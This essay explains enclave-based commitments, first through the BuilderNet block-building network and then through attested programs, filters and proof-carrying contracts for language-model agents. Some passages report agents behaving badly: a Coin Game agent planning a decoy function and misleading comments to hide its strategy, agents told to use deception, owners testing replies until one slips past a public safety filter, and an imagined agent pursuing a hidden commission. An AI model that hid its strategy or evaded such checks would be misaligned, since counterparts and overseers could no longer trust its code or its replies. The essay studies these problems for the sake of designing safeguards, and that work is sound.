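|---|---|---|
| Bid | 6 | 4 |
| Contribution | 1 | 3 |
| Final price if the validator gets 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Final price if the validator gets 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

When the validator gets 6, Row and Column each pay the amount the other bid, as in a second-price auction. If competition from other builders raises what the validator gets to 8, only half of the contributions can be refunded.

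Under this rule, a searcher never gains by bidding more than an opportunity is worth, but it may gain by bidding less. In the second case, if Row had bid 5.2 instead of 6, it would still have beaten its rival. Its refund would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.075, but it would have paid 5.125 after the refund instead of 5.5. Row's risk is that a lower bid makes the whole block less competitive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that BuilderNet does not strongly guarantee that honest bidding is the best strategy.

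The rule does reward exclusivity, because when a bundle goes to every builder, competition raises the payment to the validator and leaves little to refund. In one block from before the launch, a transaction that only Flashbots' builder could use paid 38 ETH, of which the formula would have returned 34. The sender missed this refund because the transaction had also passed through Ethereum's public queue.

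BuilderNet can also forward bundles to outside builders when it is likely to lose the auction. The sender chooses which builders may receive a bundle, and so decides how much to trust builders without attestation. In tests before the launch, BuilderNet failed about 1% of the time to forward bundles that it should have forwarded.

Some customers want a fixed rebate instead. Since 2023, major builders have let a sender specify what percentage of the transaction's fee to return and to whom, as *Combined refunds* explains. The builder deducts that amount before deciding whether to include the bundle, so a large rebate makes inclusion less likely.

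### Did the market become less concentrated?

BuilderNet attracted enough orders to build about 25% of blocks, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues. But two builders still produced most blocks in August 2025. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that by December BuilderNet had largely taken over Beaverbuild's share and the market was still concentrated.

One explanation for the concentration among builders is the structure of the market: bigger builders have an advantage, competitors have different information, and newcomers face high barriers. The leading builders used exclusive orders to become dominant, but kept their market share even when income from those orders later fell. If this explanation is right, attestation alone could never have fixed the problem, because an enclave reduces the need to trust a builder but doesn't make a small builder more likely to win.

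Builders' margins haven't shrunk either. Greenfield Capital, an investment firm, estimates that builders have kept $400 million since the start of 2024, equal to 29.4% of the $1.36 billion paid to validators. The ratio exceeded 35% in many weeks of 2026. The $400 million is an upper limit on builders' profits, because they pass a growing part of it to the suppliers of orders.

The essay *Flashbots acquires Beaverbuild* argues that private orders create a feedback loop, in which a builder that wins more blocks attracts more orders and so wins still more blocks. A dominant builder can then bid less than the full value of its block and keep the difference. The writer is promoting a competing auction, but the argument is close to that of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, and it applies to BuilderNet as much as to Titan.

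Titan has remained a separate builder. It has little to gain from joining BuilderNet, where it would have to share its exclusive orders with every other operator and return profits by a public formula. Searchers with good exclusive deals have a similar reason to stay with Titan, and they are evidently willing to send valuable trades to a builder without BuilderNet's attestation if the terms are good enough.

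### Hardware flaws and the move out of enclaves

Flashbots knew the limits of the hardware before it launched BuilderNet. In 2024, Flashbots wrote that fast enclaves fell short against remote attackers, people with physical access, and anyone who could tamper with a chip before delivery. Blockworks, a trade publication, listed similar objections from critics, including slow performance and dependence on a large chip maker, in *Can the MEV trilemma be solved with trusted execution environments?*

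Azure, the cloud provider, caused some of the trouble. In August 2025, it gave customers until 12 September to leave its older TDX machines, which would no longer start after that date. According to the operators' *Engineering Sync Readout* (2025), about one in six of the replacements had an outdated Intel component. To use these machines, which a strict checker would have rejected, the team tested software that could override the required security level.

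Two months later, researchers published the TEE.fail attack. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they used it to forge TDX evidence that passed at Intel's highest trust level despite its nonsensical measurements, and demonstrated the attack on a test instance of BuilderNet. In a network where every node receives every order, one forged node could read them all. To protect against this, BuilderNet admitted only approved operators, whose machines were in commercial data centres.

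Flashbots' longer-term answer is to prove where a machine is. Its *Mind the gap tee poc* describes a protocol that combines the chip maker's evidence with a second proof from the data centre's operator, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key would also need the operator's help.

Software flaws were easier to handle. Four new TDX vulnerabilities became public in August 2026. *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) reported that two were in software Flashbots didn't use and that Flashbots had fixed the other two on all affected systems before the announcement. It also said that BuilderNet wasn't affected because it had no untrusted users with special privileges, though the machines hosting its nodes would still get the patch.

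By December 2026, BuilderNet's welcome page carried a notice that the network was moving to a new security model and that its nodes were "not running in TEEs" in the meantime. The services that route orders and run backruns were still running in TEEs. The notice gives no reason for the change. On the original page, BuilderNet described the network as decentralised and transactions as "provably private", and promised more operators within months. The current page no longer includes either description and doesn't name any operators.

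For now, traders who send bundles to a node have to trust its operator again. *Builders' Defection and Incentive Compatibility* estimates how patient a builder would have to be for its future income to deter it from copying trades. If searchers detect copying one time in ten, Titan and Beaverbuild would stay honest as long as they valued next year's income at no less than roughly 65% to 74% of this year's. For BuilderNet, the threshold is 98%, probably because it has less future profit to lose. Its team says in *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees* that operators run their nodes at cost. The estimate doesn't include the other business that Flashbots or Nethermind would lose if they were caught cheating, which could be a great deal.

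### What were the rivals relying on?

The operators provide the strongest evidence that rivals will make valuable moves conditional on attested code. Flashbots and Beaverbuild used a system that checked every node's measurement to pool orders that had given each an advantage over the other. The evidence from searchers is weaker because many who used BuilderNet had already been sending bundles to Beaverbuild or Flashbots without attestation, and they may have stayed for the refunds. If searchers who could easily switch keep sending the same bundles after the move out of enclaves, attestation probably mattered less to them than price and reputation.

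In either case, Row could verify how BuilderNet would treat its bundle, but it learned nothing about Column's trading strategy, and Column's bids didn't depend on Row's code. BuilderNet is therefore closer to a mediator that players may decline to use than to a program game. Both traders preferred this arrangement because a searcher's strategy is its main asset.

Attesting a mediator's rules does not make them neutral. BuilderNet's *How to participate* describes a service that can place the latest quotes from market makers, firms that continuously quote prices, at the top of a block. To use it, a firm needs a key, which the BuilderNet team issues on request. A trader can learn about this privilege by reading the code, but the team decides who gets a key.

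The team also decides who can run a node. *Beyond Flashtestations* discusses moving these decisions, along with checking evidence and managing certificates, to smart contracts. That would make the rules public, but publishing the nodes' network addresses would make the nodes easier to attack. Until something like this is in place, the record is evidence of what enclaves can add among a few known companies, but it is little evidence of how they would work on strangers' machines.

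### Running rival builders' programs in one enclave

*Boost+* proposes a design that comes closer to a program game. Searchers send their bundles to a shared enclave, and builders send their block-building algorithms instead of finished blocks. The enclave runs every algorithm, plus its own standard one, on the same bundles and chooses the most valuable block. If a builder's algorithm wins, the builder receives the difference in value between its block and the second-best one, so it has no reason to misstate its block's value.

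Searchers pay according to the harm their bundles cause to others. In the earlier example, if the standard algorithm produced the winning block, Row would pay 5 and Column 1, whatever other builders offered the validator. Honest bidding is then the best strategy. When a builder's algorithm wins, honest bidding is guaranteed to be best only for bundles that don't conflict with anyone else's. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared their standard algorithm with several from BuilderNet's open-source builder on historical data, and the standard algorithm produced the most valuable block 53.2% of the time.

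The weak point is the validator, because Boost+ would pay it only 6 ETH in this example and an outside builder might offer 8. The main analysis assumes that a validator who has chosen Boost+ accepts its result, and that the enclave is perfect.

Even in a shared enclave, each builder's algorithm runs in a sandbox that prevents it from reading the other builders' algorithms, communicating with the outside or altering the bundles. Without the sandbox, builders would have good reason to withhold their best algorithms, and searchers would again have to worry that someone was copying their trades.

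## How would language-model agents use attested commitments?

The programs that sustain cooperation in the theory are short enough to analyse, but a language model is not. Its code is a fairly simple loop, and nobody can work out its next move from that code because the move depends on billions of numerical weights and on the text it has just been given.

Graphics processors such as Nvidia's H100 can keep a model's weights in protected memory, so an enclave could attest to a measurement of the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software. Column would then know exactly which agent it was facing, but not whether that agent would cooperate. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, points out that evidence is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret it.

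Matching measurements don't help much either. The clique program cooperates with its copy because its code contains that rule, which language models lack. Two copies of a language model also read different messages and usually choose their words partly at random, so one may cooperate while the other defects. Row could write messages designed to talk Column's model into cooperating. More capable models won't necessarily cooperate more. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites a benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in one-shot games.

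Designers can avoid the problem by attesting something simpler than the model, such as a short program that the model writes to play on its behalf, a filter that checks what the agent says, or a gate that controls what the agent does.

### Letting the model write the program

A model can write an ordinary program and let it choose the move. The enclave loads the program and holds the key needed to make the move, while the model stays outside and has no further influence. The counterpart then has to check a few dozen lines of code instead of a neural network.

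The counterpart's own model would probably do the checking. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this skill on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Twelve models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed the comments and then replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so that a model couldn't rely on labels. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models:

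| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, after reasoning | Scrambled names, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. But the test was easier than a program game because it didn't cover how a program would treat a defector.

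Row benefits from cooperating only if Column judges Row's program accurately enough. Suppose Column's model judges the program correctly with probability a, and Column cooperates if the model predicts cooperation and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used here, Row averages 3a with a program that cooperates and 5(1 − a) + a = 5 − 4a with one that defects. Cooperating is at least as good when a ≥ 5/7, or about 71%, and most of these models are that accurate after reasoning.

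Average accuracy is the wrong measure of Column's model if Row is trying to cheat. Row needs only one defecting program that the model misjudges, and can search for one privately by testing thousands of variants on the same model. Column would be safer using the model to look for a proof about the program, or accepting only programs simple enough to check exhaustively.

### What the models wrote

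*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also had models write programs that played against each other, with the open-weight model Kimi-K2 on both sides. In each of ten stages, each agent read its opponent's previous program, wrote a plan in English and turned it into Python code. The two programs then played a ten-round match, in which each could read the other's current code. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

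The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

Each agent was told to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where it helps. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative type, which the other two exploited only moderately. Programs written by cooperative agents mostly defended against the opponent's last strategy, while those written by deceptive agents more often tried to exploit it.

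The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the Coin Game, pure score-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of "cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move". This works well over ten rounds, but a one-shot deal between strangers has no last move to copy, so the cooperation in these matches is weak evidence that models would reach a program equilibrium in a single game.

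In one experiment, two instances of DeepSeek-V3 each had to write a program that cooperates with similar programs, a looser version of the clique program, without coordinating with each other. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 of 306 times. But both instances had the same instructions, and neither was trying to cheat. The prompt also suggested crude tests, such as counting how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the opponent's code. A defector could pass that test by adding a few unused strings.

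One agent in the Coin Game shows how a model might try to mislead someone reading its code. It noticed that its opponent always walked towards a predictable coin, and planned to simulate the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. But the instructions for writing code banned comments, and the final program also left out the decoy, so the simulation was visible. The program also assumed that its opponent would move as it had in the previous stage, without checking the opponent's new code.

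The opponent never saw the English plan. An enclave would also keep the plan private, but only the code would affect the move. A counterpart should therefore judge the code by what it does and ignore its names and comments.

### Writing a program in reply

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read a counterpart's program and write the best reply to it. The method works as follows:

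1. Hold one agent's program fixed and give its source to the model.
2. The model writes a program for the other agent.
3. Run the new program. If it crashes, return the error message to the model. If it works, return a record of the game and the scores.
4. Revise the program several times, then swap roles.

In three simple coordination games, the agents reached the best outcome almost immediately. In one of these games, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action but −30 if one chooses the second instead, so a cautious player would avoid the first action. The method was less stable in a grid world where two agents have to collect food together. Some programs didn't run, and average scores fell in later steps, so the researchers kept the best pair of programs from any step.

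In all these tasks, the agents shared a goal, so neither had a reason to deceive the other. The method would also need changes before it could support a commitment between rivals. The model reads its counterpart's code while writing the program, but the finished program doesn't read it. For a conditional promise, the attested program itself has to contain the condition.

Programs that base their moves on an opponent's code were hard to write by hand. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source, but analysing code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament instead gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent. Language models make code easier to read, but a program that calls a model during the game brings back the original problem, because its move depends on a neural network.

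### Attesting a filter around the agent

An owner who wants the model to keep talking and making decisions can attest a filter instead. In Jin and colleagues' system, described earlier, a public wrapper program runs the owner's private agent inside an enclave and applies a public safety filter to its replies and, where relevant, its tool use. The user learns from the evidence that this filter handled a given reply, but learns nothing about the agent's prompt or strategy.

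Jin and colleagues timed two filters with and without an enclave. Llama Guard 3, which classifies unsafe text, took 547 milliseconds with the enclave and 421 without it. A fact-checker that searches the web took 20.4 seconds with it and 16 without. The enclave needed a larger machine because the whole system has to fit in memory. That machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that can run the same agent.

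The neural networks ran outside the enclave. The wrapper used outside services to call GPT-5.1 for the agent and Llama Guard 3 for the safety check. The evidence shows which services the code was designed to call and how it handled their answers, but users still have to trust those services to run the right models.

A larger problem is that even a genuine filter can be wrong. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The fact-checker caught 81% of the false statements. Because the filter is public, a dishonest owner can privately test replies against it until a harmful one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows valid evidence while misleading its users, and they warn against presenting their system as proof of safety.

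A filter is also a limited tool for cooperation, because it can block an action but can't make the agent take one. A filter that blocks attacks is a useful commitment when defecting means launching an attack, but no filter can stop an agent from defecting by failing to pay.

### Requiring a proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes controlling the agent's actions instead of its words. The two sides write a contract as precise conditions that must hold at every moment, plus a goal that triggers payment. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract. Before each tool use, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action can't break the conditions. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is valid.

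Both sides use remote attestation to check the Airlock's software before signing, so anyone can host it, including either side. The Airlock also holds whatever the contract protects, such as a deposit or a document, which makes the arrangement a form of key custody.

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has these terms:

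| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Budget | Commitments never exceed €2,000, including fees |
| Passport | Only the designated consulate may receive it |
| Hotels | Each one needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Payment | The Airlock holds €300 in escrow, separate from the travel budget, and releases it to the agency when the agent proves the goal |
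| Refund | The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

No formula can define a good hotel, so the two sides choose a language model and a prompt when they sign, and accept the model's ratings as final.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an imagined session in which the agency's agent is not entirely honest. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, and gets the same recorded answer when it asks again. Another hotel gets an 8, and the agent books it for €900. Later, someone sends a fraudulent email asking for the passport, and the Airlock blocks the reply because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the fraud or the conflict of interest to block these actions. It also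 rejects the agent's claim for its fee when the claim comes too early, and pays only once the visa has come through.

### What the agent has to prove

Let C(s) mean that the state s satisfies the contract's conditions. A state is a record of everything relevant, such as money committed and documents sent. Each tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that using the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′, either along the way or at the end. The agent sees only part of the state. For every state s that fits what it sees and satisfies C, the agent must prove two things:

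- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, so the model covers this use of the tool.
- C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

The agent has to justify only its next step, not its whole plan. Suppose that, after the €900 booking, it wants to book another night at a price of up to m. This could add as much as m to the spending record, so the agent has to prove that 900 + m ≤ 2,000, which means m can be at most €1,100.

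The world may change while the agent is finding a proof, so the Airlock keeps running a control routine that checks for problems such as an approaching deadline. The agent states how many steps of this routine its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state that could arise during those steps. If the agent takes too long, it has to start again from a newer view of the world.

The main theorem states that the conditions hold from the start of the contract until it closes, however hostile the agent is. Ciliberto and colleagues have published the definitions and proofs in Lean, which checks them by computer. The theorem rests on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions:

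- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models cover everything that can happen while a tool is running.
- The control routine starts the contract in an acceptable state and keeps it there.
- The Airlock runs as specified.
- Its records match the real world.
- The written conditions capture the protection that the two sides want.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

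Attestation helps justify the assumptions about the Airlock's software, but it can't show that a hotel will honour a booking or that the contract's conditions make sense. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent could satisfy every condition with a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to win a high rating from the chosen model.

The host can still switch the Airlock off, which would block both the payment and the refund. The deadline is guaranteed only while the Airlock is running, so a cautious family would put the €300 in a public smart contract with its own refund date.

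Ciliberto and colleagues haven't tested the system in use. Nobody yet knows how often ordinary people would sign contracts that don't match what they meant, how often agents would find proofs in time, or what the arrangement would cost. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract, and leaves several agents with shared resources to a second paper. Two owners could still use the system to cooperate in a simple Prisoner's Dilemma. The Airlock would hold both payments and release them together, much like a mediator, and neither agent would have to read the other's code.

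### What the counterpart learns

The three approaches give the counterpart different information and leave different ways to cheat:

| | Program written by the model | Filter around the agent | Proof for each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the counterpart learns | The exact rule that chooses the move | Which checks a reply went through | Which outcomes the agent's actions can't cause |
| What stays private | The model and its reasons for choosing the rule | The agent and its prompt | The agent and its strategy |
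| How an owner can still cheat | Write code that misleads the reader | Find replies that fool the filter, or do nothing | Exploit a gap in the contract or an error in a tool model |
| Evidence so far | Simulated games without enclaves | A working system on a real enclave | Computer-checked theorems and an imagined session |

The program written by the model best suits a one-shot deal with a clear cooperative move, because it's the only one of the three that can make Row's move depend on Column's code, as program equilibrium requires. Proof-carrying contracts suit longer jobs, where nobody can write down the right sequence of moves beforehand. A filter gives the weakest commitment, but it requires the least from the agent's owner and already runs at a tolerable speed.

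### Cheaper proofs

Proof-based rules such as FairBot used to look impractical because they require a search for proofs. AI systems that write formal proofs make this search much easier. Ciliberto and colleagues let any model do the search, since a mistaken or dishonest prover can waste time but can't get a false statement accepted. Lean's existing automation can handle simple conditions, such as staying within a budget, and the agent can send harder ones to a specialised prover.

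The same tools could make programs written by models easier to trust. A model could write a program together with a proof that it cooperates with a given class of counterparts, so Column wouldn't have to rely on another model's reading of the code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* didn't test this. Duclaux and colleagues proved results about eight small programs, with most of the proofs coming from AI agents. They expect richer games to need increasingly automated proof search. They add that Lean's proof checks could serve as a reward for training better provers, which would further reduce the effort required.

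A proof supplied from outside has to reach both programs, though. Suppose two FairBots each try a suggested proof first and fall back on a full search if they don't receive one. If Row's host withholds the proof, Row's enclave starts a full search and runs out of time. Column's enclave has received its own proof and cooperates, so Row has in effect defected. The programs can prevent this by confirming that both have checked their proofs before either moves, although a host could still stop its enclave after that.

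Making proofs easier to find helps when the proof concerns a short program or the effects of a single action, but it doesn't make a large neural network predictable. The owners must still decide what the proof should show, and this may become the step that takes the most work as finding proofs gets easier.

### Have agents negotiated inside enclaves?

Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Sahara AI, demonstrated their filter with a Telegram chatbot. Users could ask the chatbot for evidence that the filter had checked a reply. This was a vendor's demonstration, and the chatbot was answering questions, not bargaining with a rival.

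Bottazzi and Park studied bargaining itself, in the NDAI setting described earlier, but they only told the models about an enclave without using one. Cost was one reason. A more basic one was that they measured how much the seller's agent revealed, and a real enclave of this kind would hide that conversation from everyone, including the researchers. They also built a prototype of a matchmaking app that would reveal two people's profiles only if they were compatible, but they gave up using it as a test because the profiles varied too much to score reliably.

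The averages reported earlier hide large differences between models. When an attestation check passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure score from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its score from 0.57 to 0.16. GPT-5.2 already disclosed more when told that it was in an enclave, and the check barely changed its behaviour. An owner therefore can't assume that a model will respond sensibly to good evidence.

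A model can't inspect its own hardware, so it can't tell from its input whether the text "attestation passed" is true. It would be safer to have ordinary code verify the other side's evidence. That code could refuse to start the model if the check fails and hand over the invention if it passes, leaving the model only to bargain over the price.
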